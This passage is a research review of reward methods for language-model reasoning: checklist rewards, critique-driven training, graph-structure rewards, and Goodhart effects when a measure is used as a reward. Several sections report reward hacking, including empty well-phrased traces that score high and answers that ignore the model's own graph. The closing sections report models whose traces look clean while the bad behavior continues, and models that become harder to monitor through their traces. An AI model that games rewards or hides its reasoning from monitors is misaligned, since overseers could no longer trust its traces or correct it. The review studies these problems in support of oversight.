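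Liu and colleagues trained each of five models with and without TCR and had GPT-4.1 compare the two versions' answers to 480 open-ended questions from three test sets. The margin is the share of comparisons that the TCR model won minus the share it lost, averaged over the test sets. The intervals come from pooling all the questions.

| Model | Margin in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 | 0.2 to 16.0 |
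| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.9 | 1.9 to 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 0.6 to 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | −0.6 to 15.0 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 7.8 | −1.5 to 14.6 |

Two of the five intervals include zero, and the other three only just exclude it. All five margins are positive, which is encouraging, but the models share their training data, test questions and judge, so the results aren't independent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares every model with a common baseline, TCR raised the length-controlled win rate by between 0.02 and 2 points.

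The subtraction seems to matter. Models trained with it beat models trained on the raw checklist reward by 1.7 to 8.8 points. On AlpacaEval, adding the raw checklist reward improved the length-controlled win rate for three models and lowered it for the other two. However, removing the subtraction also makes the bonus larger, from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example. The comparison doesn't rule out that a smaller weight on the raw reward would have worked just as well.

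In another ablation, on Qwen2.5-7B, TCR beat both a general rating of the whole trace and a seven-item checklist that was the same for every question. This is better evidence for the central idea because it suggests that the benefit comes from considerations specific to each question, not just from scoring the trace.

Language models did nearly all the judging. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, a Qwen3 model scored the traces, another reward model scored the answers, and GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also favoured the TCR models on the smallest test set, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 alone. But no people compared the answers, and there is no report of anyone asking people whether GPT-4o had correctly inferred the reasons for their preferences.

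### Critiquing guesses about what a user wants

Some considerations don't appear even in a preferred answer. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who is uncomfortable sharing their real-time location but wants to keep family updated. A service that automatically sends a location pin on arrival would respect the literal request, but it would also create a log of the person's movements, which someone who values privacy would probably dislike.

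Their method, Critique-Driven Reasoning Alignment (CDRA), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tries to train models to make such inferences. It starts with 3,000 pairs of a stated preference and a question. A language model plays five roles (a sociologist, a psychologist, a pragmatist, a teacher and a contrarian) and proposes hypotheses about what the user really wants. Further steps build on each hypothesis, and the method drops the weaker branches. An evaluator such as GPT-4.1 then critiques every step and scores it from −1 to 1.

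Li and colleagues train a critic on this data. For each step, the critic writes a critique and then a score based on it. The policy first learns to imitate the highest-scoring chains, then trains with a variant of GRPO that gives every token the score of its step. A token's advantage depends on how its score compares with the scores at the same token position in a group of five responses. If the scores at one position are 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35, the advantages are about +1.2, +1.0, 0, −1.0 and −1.2.

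The method doesn't add up step scores, so it avoids the problem that summation caused in the PURE experiments. But comparing by position can mix different kinds of step, because the same position might fall in an early hypothesis in one response and in the final recommendation in another.

Li and colleagues describe the training as combining numerical and natural-language feedback, but the update formula includes only the scores. The critic generates each critique before the score, which can make the score more accurate, but the policy never receives the critiques.

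The critic's instructions reserve the highest scores for creative leaps that uncover a hidden motivation. A step that restates the preference or proposes a direct solution without a deeper insight gets at most 0.39. One published example suggests that bold inferences can lead to answers that conflict with the stated preference. A user whose family has allergies wants to avoid any activities that involve animals. The chains infer a desire for predictability, tranquillity and family bonding, and one ends by recommending birdwatching. The evaluator gave that answer 0.83. Birdwatching plainly involves animals, although watching from a distance probably wouldn't set off an allergy.

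### Small gains over simpler training

A judge model assessed the responses to 300 test questions. A response counted as "deep alignment" if it uncovered an unstated preference, expanded on it creatively, or supported the user's decision thoughtfully.

| Training | No preference errors | Deep alignment | Risk of misleading the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted to reason first) | 59.7% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
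| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.3% | 75.0% | 34.7% |
| GRPO with an ordinary reward model | 83.7% | 70.3% | 30.7% |
| CDRA | 84.7% | 76.3% | 32.3% |

CDRA beat supervised fine-tuning by four responses out of 300 on each of the first two measures, so most of the improvement over the untrained model doesn't require a critic. It's also disappointing that CDRA, which is meant to teach defensive reasoning, misled users slightly more often than ordinary GRPO. CDRA did better on PrefEval, a benchmark of stated preferences, with a misleading rate of 21.0% against 27.3% for GRPO, but just prompting the untrained model to reason first gave 20.3%.

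An ablation tests the critiques and the step scores separately. Deep alignment was 70.3% with neither, 73.0% with step scores alone, 74.7% with critiques alone and 76.3% with both. This order is consistent with both components helping, but with 300 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Unlike TCR, CDRA has a human evaluation. People rated how well models adapted to a user over ten turns of conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. CDRA averaged 3.92 and Tree Preference Optimization (TPO) averaged 3.86. Every single-turn score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each is an average of five ratings. If so, CDRA's lead is a total of three points over fifty ratings of each method.

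People rated TPO higher than GRPO (3.86 versus 3.18), but the judge model found deep alignment in more of GRPO's responses (70.3% versus 36.3%). The conversations people rated differed from the judge's test questions, which may explain the reversal. Li and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of 300 sampled evaluations. Still, the judge may give more credit than people do to the kind of insight that CDRA's critic rewards.

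### Human input and empty reasons

The methods differ in how much people contribute and in how they stop a model from earning reward for giving reasons that sound good but don't affect its conclusion.

| Method | Text that earns the reward | Human input | Guard against empty reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale reward | A reward model's list of reasons | Experts' verdicts and written reasons | Vague reasons score zero, and the verdict must be right |
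| TCR | The policy's whole trace | Mostly human choices between two answers | The trace can add at most 0.05 to the reward |
| CDRA | Each step of the policy's response | Little beyond the users' stated preferences | Merely restating a preference scores low |

The rationale reward guards best against generic reasons, because the experts' reasons are about particular facts. To match "the losing set never names Tips", a model has to notice that the name is missing, not just write that one response is more relevant.

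A model can mention the considerations on a TCR checklist in its trace without thinking about them. In one published case, where the question is about the major challenges facing education, the TCR-trained model's trace contains a plan to identify categories, give examples, consider different stakeholders and be comprehensive. The trace doesn't include any stakeholder's actual problem, and nearly the same plan would work for a question about transport. The final answer does cover more ground than the one from the model trained without TCR, so the plan may have helped. TCR also made responses longer during training while final answers on AlpacaEval stayed about the same length, but this would be expected whether the policy was learning to think more or just to mention more considerations.

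CDRA discourages this kind of empty step but gives the policy an incentive to make up inferences. The critic gives low scores to steps that add nothing, so the policy has to add something, and no user is there to correct a wrong inference.

Human reasons are expensive to collect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that needing them limits how far their method can scale. Researchers could use existing data to check whether inferred reasons are an adequate substitute. HelpSteer3 contains both the preferred answers and the experts' explanations, so GPT-4o could write checklists without seeing the explanations, and researchers could count how many of the experts' reasons appear in them. Unlike the models in the Qwen team's evaluation, GPT-4o would know which answer the experts preferred, but it could still miss much of what they cared about.

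## Rewarding the structure of the reasoning

Rewards based on considerations need a person or a model to identify which considerations matter. A reward for structure avoids this by using a program to turn the trace into a graph and score how the steps connect, regardless of their content. This reward takes few resources to compute and works on tasks with no answer key, but a bad argument can also score well if its steps connect in the right way.

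### From a trace to a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, and studies differ on what should count as each.

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, treat each kind of step as a node. They link two kinds if a step of one comes directly after a step of the other. (This group developed neither the Alignment Score nor Rationale Consistency.)
- Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, have the model write its own graph. Each step is a node, and the model lists the earlier steps it follows from. (They are not the group behind TCR.)
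- Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use a graph from outside the trace. Its nodes are medical concepts, such as diseases and drugs, and its links are known relations between them.

The Alignment Score's matrix of pairwise entropies is similar, but it needs a reference chain. A program needs no reference to check whether the graph is connected, whether a path leads from the question to the answer, how many steps lead nowhere, and how densely the nodes are linked.

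The digit-sum trace about 91 would pass most of these checks because it has no missing steps, even though one step is a false rule.

### SARL and the small-world reward

SARL (Structure Aware Reinforcement Learning) trains a model without using correct answers. For each trace, it embeds every step and groups similar embeddings into clusters. In mathematics, the number of clusters is about the square root of the number of steps. Each cluster is meant to represent a function such as planning, calculating or checking, and becomes one node in a graph.

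The reward has two ingredients. The clustering coefficient C measures how often a node's neighbors are also linked to each other, averaged over the nodes with at least two neighbors. L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. The structure reward is

SR = ½C + 1/(1 + L)

Network scientists call a graph "small-world" when it combines high clustering with short distances. Suppose a trace has four kinds of step, A to D.

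| Links | C | L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 0 | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus A–C | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| Every pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(A common alternative counts D, which has only one neighbor, as having a clustering of 0. The second row's C is then 0.58.)

The first row could represent an orderly argument, with four setup steps, then four derivations, four calculations and four checks. Shuffling the 16 steps at random would leave the clusters unchanged but link most pairs of clusters, so the reward would typically rise to about 0.9. The formula therefore rewards moving back and forth between kinds of step, whether or not the order makes sense.

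Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a physics-style problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The reward rose from 0.43 to 1.0, and the new trace had four nodes and six links, so every kind of step was linked to every other.

Strictly speaking, a small-world graph is more clustered than a random graph with the same number of links. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), for example, compares each graph with randomized versions in which every node keeps its number of links. SARL drops this comparison because the usual approximation becomes unstable for small, sparse graphs. The concern is reasonable, but without the comparison, a model can raise its reward just by adding links.

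Training seems to have made the graphs denser without making them more small-world. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the share of possible links that were present rose from 0.129 before training to 0.278 afterwards. A random graph's expected clustering equals that share. Transitivity, which is closely related to C, rose from 0.135 to 0.288, so it was about 1.05 times the random level before training and 1.04 times afterwards. The comparison is crude because these figures are averages over thousands of graphs.

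### SARL's results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 933 past competition problems and compared several rewards, all with GRPO.

| Training reward | AIME25 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct answers | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 42.9% | 71.1% |
| Low uncertainty in the model's outputs | 44.6% | 71.5% |
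| SARL, distance term only | 40.4% | 71.0% |
| SARL, clustering term only | 45.8% | 72.0% |
| SARL | 45.8% | 72.2% |

SARL has the highest average even though it used no answers. But the averages for all six rewards are within 1.2 points of each other, and each comes from a single run. Such different rewards may give nearly the same result because they share a simpler effect.

Some of the gain may come from shorter responses. Before training, the model's responses on AIME25 averaged 7,728 tokens, and the limit in training was 8,192. If the tests had the same limit, many responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer. All the trained models for which the paper gives lengths wrote shorter responses, so more responses may have finished within the limit. A run with random rewards would help to show how much of the gain depends on structure, but the paper doesn't report one.

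The length explanation would also explain a surprising result. Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses per AIME25 problem from the untrained model and selected the one with the highest structure reward. The selected response was correct for 50% of the problems, compared with 23% for a random response. Exactly 50% of the problems had at least one correct response among the 256, so the selection found a correct response every time there was one. A score with no access to content seems unlikely to judge mathematics this well, but it could select correct responses if unfinished responses had low scores and nearly all the finished ones were correct.

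Selecting among the trained model's responses gave 60% accuracy, although 80% of the problems had at least one correct response. Accuracy was already 60% with 64 samples, and increasing the number of samples to 256 raised only the structure reward, from 0.77 to 0.82.

The gains are less consistent in another model family. For Llama-3.2-3B, SARL raised the average from 18.7% to 20.7%, while training on correct answers raised it to 23.3%. On MATH500, the largest of the four benchmarks, SARL added 0.3 points, compared with 5.7 for training on correct answers.

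SARL is attractive mainly because it also works on open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 prompts about subjects such as planning, advice and creative writing, then tested it on WildBench, where a judge model scores the responses. SARL raised the score from 29.9 to 39.0 with GRPO and to 40.3 with PPO, while DPO on human-preference-style labels raised it only to 30.3. Code improved the most, from 14.7 to about 30, while creative writing rose from 51.0 to 55.3 with GRPO.

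Two other judge models also ranked the SARL versions first and second. On AlpacaEval, however, the GRPO version had a length-controlled win rate of 27.0%, slightly below the 27.6% of the model trained for low uncertainty. The evidence that SARL improves open-ended answers is fairly good, but it doesn't establish that better-structured reasoning caused the improvement.

### The Graph Reasoning Paradigm

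SARL has to infer a graph from ordinary text. In the Graph Reasoning Paradigm, the model writes the graph itself, giving each step a number, a list of parent steps and one of seven labels. For example, "known" marks the conditions of the problem, "aggregate" marks a conclusion drawn from several steps, and "reflect" marks a review of an earlier step.

Liu and colleagues first taught models the format with about 52,000 examples. A large model had solved each problem in ordinary prose, and another had translated the solution into a graph. They then trained with reinforcement learning, adding five structural scores to the usual reward for a correct answer:

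- format, which includes rules such as at least two parents for an "aggregate" step and none for a "known" step;
- connectivity, which is 1/n for a graph in n separate pieces;
- the share of tokens that belong to steps on a route from the start to the answer;
- reachability, which is 1 if such a route exists and 0 if it doesn't;
- reverse search, which is the share of steps from which the answer can be reached.

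All five depend on links the model declares. Suppose a trace about 91 has four steps: the question, a failed attempt to divide by 3, the factorization 7 × 13, and the answer. If no later step lists the failed attempt as a parent, the reverse-search score is 3/4. The model could get full marks by listing that attempt as a parent of the answer, even though the answer doesn't depend on it. It could also leave the attempt out, making the trace tidier but less complete.

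To keep these scores from outweighing correctness, Liu and colleagues compare right traces only with other right traces, and wrong ones only with wrong ones. If r is the share of right answers in the group, the advantages are

right answer: (1 − r) + max(0, structural score − average for right answers)

wrong answer: −r + min(0, structural score − average for wrong answers)

Suppose two of four traces are right and two are wrong, and each pair has structural scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The right traces then get 0.7 and 0.5, and the wrong ones get −0.5 and −0.7, in that order. Good structure adds a bonus only when the answer is right, and bad structure adds a penalty only when it is wrong.

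These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 38.1% | 10.0% |
| Examples in ordinary prose | 76.5% | 67.8% | 31.5% |
| Examples as graphs | 81.6% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Graph examples, then ordinary GRPO | 88.8% | 79.9% | 43.8% |
| Graph examples, then the full method | 91.2% | 82.5% | 46.7% |
| Full method without reachability | 87.5% | 79.3% | 40.2% |
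| Full method without reachability or reverse search | 83.1% | 76.6% | 35.8% |
| Full method without the separate comparison | 84.2% | 76.2% | 32.5% |

The full method beats ordinary GRPO by 2 to 3 points. Most of the improvement over the base model comes from the examples and from ordinary reinforcement learning. Examples written as graphs worked better than the same problems in prose, but the graphs had also been through automated checks for coherence, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

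In the last row, which combines the same structural scores with ordinary GRPO advantages, accuracy on AIME24 was 32.5%, below the 40.0% the model had before any reinforcement learning. Rewarding structure lowered accuracy unless the algorithm protected correctness. The method also did worse than ordinary GRPO when reachability was missing from the structural scores.

The connectivity and token-share scores mainly made traces shorter. Without them, the average trace length on AIME24 rose from 7,040 to 22,500, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

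### Overlap with a known path

A knowledge graph offers some protection against invented links because its facts come from outside the model. Kansal and Jha used a medical one in which each fact has the form (concept, relation, concept). A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from paths through the graph, so every question had a known chain of facts leading to its answer.

They compared four kinds of reward:

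- Correctness, for the final answer.
- Similarity, for sharing words with an expert trace, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written.
- Thinking quality, for the look of careful reasoning. Half of the score required only more than 20 characters of reasoning, and the rest depended on words such as "first" and "therefore" and on numbered lists.
- Path overlap, for naming the concepts on the known path. The score is 1.2 times the share of the path's words that the trace contains, plus 0.3 if it contains at least two, with a penalty for repetition.

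They trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 worked examples, then used 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The test had 3,675 questions.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (worked examples only) | 70.86% |
| Path overlap | 79.29% |
| Correctness (+1 or 0) | 79.46% |
| Correctness (+0.1 or −1) | 79.54% |
| Path overlap and correctness (+1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| Path overlap and correctness (+0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |
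| All four kinds, with correctness as +1 or 0 | 55.21% |

Kansal and Jha report that the thinking-quality reward was often unstable and led to reward hacking, with traces that did nothing useful. This is plausible, since a model can write "first" and "therefore" without reasoning any better. But they give no result for that reward alone. The collapse to 55% came when it was combined with rewards for path overlap and ordinary correctness, and those two together had already done worse than no reinforcement learning.

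The best result combined path overlap with a penalty for wrong answers, and beat correctness alone by 2.7 points. Kansal and Jha credit the penalty with making the combination work, but the reward values don't support that explanation. The penalty only widens the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to 1.1. GRPO uses only reward differences within a group, and each group here had two outputs, so correctness rewards with and without the penalty should produce almost identical updates. Without path overlap, their results were almost identical, at 79.46% and 79.54%, but with path overlap they were 14 points apart. Either training varied greatly from run to run or the software did something the paper doesn't describe. In both cases, a lead of 2.7 points is weak evidence for path overlap.

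When Kansal and Jha skipped the worked examples in a separate set of experiments, adding path overlap to the correctness reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points at all three training sizes. Their larger 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.95% with worked examples alone and 83.62% with the full method, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from path overlap and how much from ordinary reinforcement learning.

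Path overlap also ignores the links between concepts. It counts a concept wherever it appears in the trace, even in a false statement. In one published example, a 17-year-old with bone cancer may need a drug to build muscle. In its trace, the model mentions the cancer, the steroid oxandrolone and pregnancy, which are all on the known path, and correctly picks the risk of birth defects as the main concern. But it also describes the patient as "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and undermines the argument for that answer.

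A later study, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), gives the path reward only when the answer is correct. A model therefore can't earn this reward by listing the right concepts and then choosing the wrong option, but a correct answer can still come with a false explanation.

### From correlated structure to rewarded structure

The case for these rewards starts from a correlation. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built graphs from the internal activity of models solving mathematics problems. A reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs returned to earlier nodes more often than an ordinary model did, and its graphs had a much higher small-world index.

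That doesn't show that making a graph more small-world improves the reasoning. A model that checks its work will repeat earlier kinds of steps, so good reasoning could produce the structure without depending on it.

Part of the correlation also conflicts with SARL's reward, which favors shorter average distances. The reasoning model's graphs had longer ones, along with higher clustering. Their small-world index was still higher because Minegishi and colleagues compared each graph with a random one. They also found that training a model on a better set of examples led to both higher accuracy and wider graphs, but the examples could have caused each separately.

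*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) labels the role of each sentence in a model's reasoning, such as claim, evidence or qualification, and scores whether the roles and the transitions between them fit a theory of argument. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. Training with the score as a reward on grade-school mathematics improved on the base model by 9.9% and worked better than rewarding correct answers alone.

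The correlation between structural scores and accuracy gives some support for rewarding structure, although it may partly reflect easier benchmarks having both higher accuracy and higher scores. On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same structural score (0.581 and 0.582), but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 92% and Claude's was 32%.

A more direct test is to require a structure and measure the results. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four small models to write graphs of calculations or proof steps instead of prose. For arithmetic, a program runs the graph to get the answer. The table gives average scores on five datasets, the last two of which require a proof that matches the reference.

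| Dataset | Prose examples | Graph examples | Prose with GRPO | Graph examples, then graph GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| iGSM | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| MATH | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Entailment | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ProofWriter | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

Graphs with reinforcement learning did best on four datasets, but on MATH they scored 0.19, less than a third of the score for prose with GRPO. Senatorov and colleagues partly attribute this to models having memorized MATH solutions in prose. Another likely reason is that many competition problems can't be solved with a short chain of arithmetic. The comparison on the other datasets also gives graphs an advantage, because the prose model went straight into GRPO without first learning from examples. When models learned only from examples, without reinforcement learning, graphs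 did better than prose on two datasets, worse on two and the same on one.

Their reward included a term for overlap with a reference graph. Removing that term changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8k+ from 43.9% to 44.0%, so rewarding matches with the reference's intermediate values did not measurably improve accuracy there. Removing either the reward for valid format or the reward for a correct result lowered accuracy by a little over one percentage point.

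They also tested whether the models used their graphs when answering. GSM8k+ takes familiar word problems and redefines plus, minus, times and divide, so the remembered answers become wrong. Qwen3-4B wrote a graph that gave the right result 44% of the time. When it also had to state an answer after the graph, that answer was right only 0.2% of the time, and 42% of the time it was the answer to the original problem. The model often wrote a correct graph and then gave an answer that didn't follow from it, even though its training rewarded agreement between the two.

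On the other datasets, the answer depended on the graph more often. When Senatorov and colleagues edited a graph, the old answer followed from the original graph and the new answer followed from the edited one in 40% to 52% of cases. Reinforcement learning raised this share on all three datasets where the test applied, with the largest increase on MATH, from 21% to 40%.

These experiments suggest that imposing a structure can help when the structure fits the task and the reward still includes correctness. They give little reason to think that a structure found in good traces will improve reasoning wherever it is imposed.

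### Whether people prefer the rewarded structures

None of these evaluations measured whether people preferred traces with the rewarded structure. Kim and Yang came closest, with three researchers labeling the roles of 400 sentences. Those labels tested whether the classifier could recognize a claim or a piece of evidence, but not whether readers wanted the sentences in that order. Automated checks screened the graphs for the Graph Reasoning Paradigm, and judge models scored SARL's open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't replace human assessment.

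The gains in accuracy don't depend on such a test, but without one we can't conclude that these methods improved reasoning alignment, and they may have made it worse. After SARL training, traces on AIME25 returned to an earlier kind of step about twice as often as before. Frequent returns are also typical of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* found R1's raw traces harder to interpret than summaries of them.

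Researchers could test this with little effort by showing readers two correct solutions to the same problem, one with a high structure reward and one with a low one, and asking which they would rather check. SARL's formula gives an orderly four-stage solution a score of 0.38, and many readers would probably choose it over one that scores 1.

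## Whether a measurement still holds after a model is trained on it

SARL's structure reward rose during training, but nobody asked readers whether the traces had improved. When a measurement is also used as a reward, a higher score could mean that the model reasons better or only that it has learned what scores well.

### How a score can rise without better reasoning

A diagnostic can be accurate about the traces a model usually writes and wrong about a few unusual ones. If those unusual traces score highest, training the model to raise its score makes them common.

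Suppose half of a model's traces are sound and score 0.9, and 49% are unsound and score 0.2. The remaining 1% are empty but well phrased, and the judge mistakenly gives them 1.0. Of the traces that score above 0.8, 50 out of 51 are sound, so the score looks like an excellent diagnostic.

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the policy that maximizes the training objective gives each trace a probability proportional to

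starting probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the table, β is 0.1 for light training and 0.02 for heavy training.

| | Before training | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound traces | 50% | 95% | 25% |
| Unsound traces | 49% | under 1% | 0% |
| Empty traces | 1% | 5% | 75% |
| Average score | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Light training nearly doubles the share of sound traces and raises the average score. Heavy training reduces that share to half its starting level, yet the average score rises further. The score for any given trace stays the same throughout, so the average changes only because the mix of traces does.

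Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. This has happened in training on PRM scores, where the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. A measurement can still sometimes be used as a reward, but the score alone can't show when to stop training.

### Three checks after training

Researchers can check a trained model in three ways, which rule out different problems.

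- They can repeat the same measurement with the same judge on new questions. This shows that the model can earn the reward on questions it hasn't practiced. The heavily trained model in the example would pass easily.
- They can keep the measurement but change the judge model or the subject. If the gain disappears with a new judge, the model probably learned the old judge's quirks. If it disappears in a new subject, the model probably learned habits that suit the training data. But two judges can share a weakness, and both might give full marks to an empty trace.
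- They can use an independent measure, which defines good reasoning differently and relies on different evidence. Examples include ratings from people and a program that checks each step.

Accuracy is the most common independent measure, and it exposed the policies that earned high PRM scores while getting almost everything wrong. But it is a poor check on the reasoning. In an iGSM experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on word problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it correctly answered 82% of new problems up to the maximum length seen in training. Most of those correct answers were on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy was only 20%, not far above the 15% from always answering 0.

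Their step-checking program is a much better independent measure, but it also has a gap. It checks that each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right, but not that the step uses the right operation. In the manatee problem, one step should add 21 and 18, which gives 16 modulo 23. A step that multiplied them and correctly got 10 would also pass. This matters little for a model that has learned only from valid traces. But if the program's result were used as the reward, that reward would not discourage the model from multiplying instead of adding.

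So an independent measure doesn't have to be perfect. Its main advantage is that training hasn't searched for its gaps.

### Rationale Consistency before and after training

The most complete before-and-after data come from the Qwen team's reward models. Wang and colleagues measured Rationale Consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that a model also gives. They measured it before training, after training on verdicts alone, and after training with the rationale reward. All the training used HelpSteer3, so creative writing was a new domain for the models, with different annotators.

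| | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Reasoning may decay when training doesn't reward it. Training on verdicts alone lowered the score by 16% on HelpSteer3 and by 30% in creative writing. The verdict-only model earned almost the same verdict reward as the other model, but its reasons steadily got worse and ended about 24% lower on the rationale reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking the evidence takes effort and hardly affects the verdict reward, so the model replaces it with cues that are easier to use.

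The kinds of reasons also changed. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in the reasons, such as vague claims, remarks about style alone, and praise for one response with no comparison to the other. One-sided praise rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0% with verdict-only training, and fell to 0.05% with the rationale reward. They infer that the verdict-only model often picks a winner and then praises it.

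The fall to 0.05% is limited evidence of better judgment. The experts' lists leave out praise, so praise could rarely earn any reward, and a model could learn to stop praising without learning to judge any better. The rise to 62.0% is more informative because the verdict reward doesn't depend on whether a reason is praise or criticism.

Similarly, 98.7% of the reasons cited specific evidence after training with the rationale reward. The reward gives vague reasons a score of zero, so training favors specific ones, but a reason can cite a specific line and still be wrong about it.

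The table can also be read as showing that most of the gain from rewarding reasons stayed in the training domain. The score rose by 0.121 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.014 in creative writing. The creative-writing test has 207 comparisons, and the table has no error bars. If scores for single comparisons have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is a guess, the standard error of each average is about 0.017, so a rise of 0.014 could easily be chance. The paper's summary of the improvement, from 25% to 37%, gives only the HelpSteer3 result.

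The two readings are compatible because they use different baselines. Compared with the verdict-only model, the rationale reward added 0.161 on HelpSteer3 and 0.085 in creative writing, so about half of the benefit carried over. This is the relevant comparison for a developer choosing between the two rewards, and it favors the rationale reward. The starting model is the better baseline for judging whether the model has learned to give human reasons in general, and compared with that baseline, the model has barely improved outside the training domain.

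Wang and colleagues also changed the judge, using Qwen3-Turbo to match reasons during training and DeepSeek-R1 to match them for the table. The HelpSteer3 gain is therefore unlikely to come only from Qwen3-Turbo's quirks. DeepSeek-R1 agreed closely with another Qwen judge, but that comparison used models that hadn't trained on the measure. Judges that agree about ordinary reasons could still disagree about reasons that a model has learned to write for one of them. The table doesn't include Qwen3-Turbo's scores, so it can't show how much of the gain disappeared when the judge changed.

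Some of the paper's other results are closer to independent checks. The rationale reward also improved verdicts on two benchmarks, and a policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote better creative responses. These results suggest that the training was useful, but they don't test the rationales.

### The case for keeping some measurements out of training

A developer who trains on every available measurement has no good way to tell whether any of them still works. Keeping at least one out of training solves this if it differs enough from the reward. If the held-out measurement is another language model with nearly the same instructions as the reward, it may share too many of the reward's mistakes.

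A held-out measure can also become less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good models and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. By chance alone, that score will be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value on average. The team can correct for this by measuring the chosen model again on new questions, but repeated selection also favors any model that exploits a gap in the measure. Selection is a much weaker pressure than training, since it picks among a few models and doesn't adjust every token.

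The argument is stronger when people read traces to look for misconduct. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean, roughly, how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, or is about to do, from its trace and actions. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalizing bad reasoning in the trace had made traces look clean but left the bad behavior intact. This problem is harder to notice than a monitor that raises too many alarms, because a clean-looking trace gives people no reason to investigate.

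However, keeping a measurement out of training gives up a signal that might have improved the reasoning. A held-out measurement can detect a decline in the reasoning but can't prevent it. The verdict-only reward model's reasons got worse even though it received no reward for them.

A partial compromise is to reward the reasons a model gives in its final response without scoring the trace that precedes them. Wang and colleagues' reward scores a list of reasons that the judge model must give, whereas TCR, SARL and PRMs score the reasoning trace itself. But a policy update based on the response's reward also changes the trace that led to it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on outputs alone can make traces less transparent, even on tasks outside the training set.

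### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

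A rule like this is easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had scored traces in some training runs for recent models. It found no clear sign that this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic called the exposure accidental, which suggests it also intends to keep traces out of the reward.

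Other published training recipes have much the same effect, perhaps for different reasons. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, two models from 2025, learned mainly from whether their final answers were correct. DeepSeek avoided process reward models for practical reasons, so its choice isn't evidence of a policy to protect monitoring.

Keeping graders away from the trace may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect signs of lower monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures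 imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

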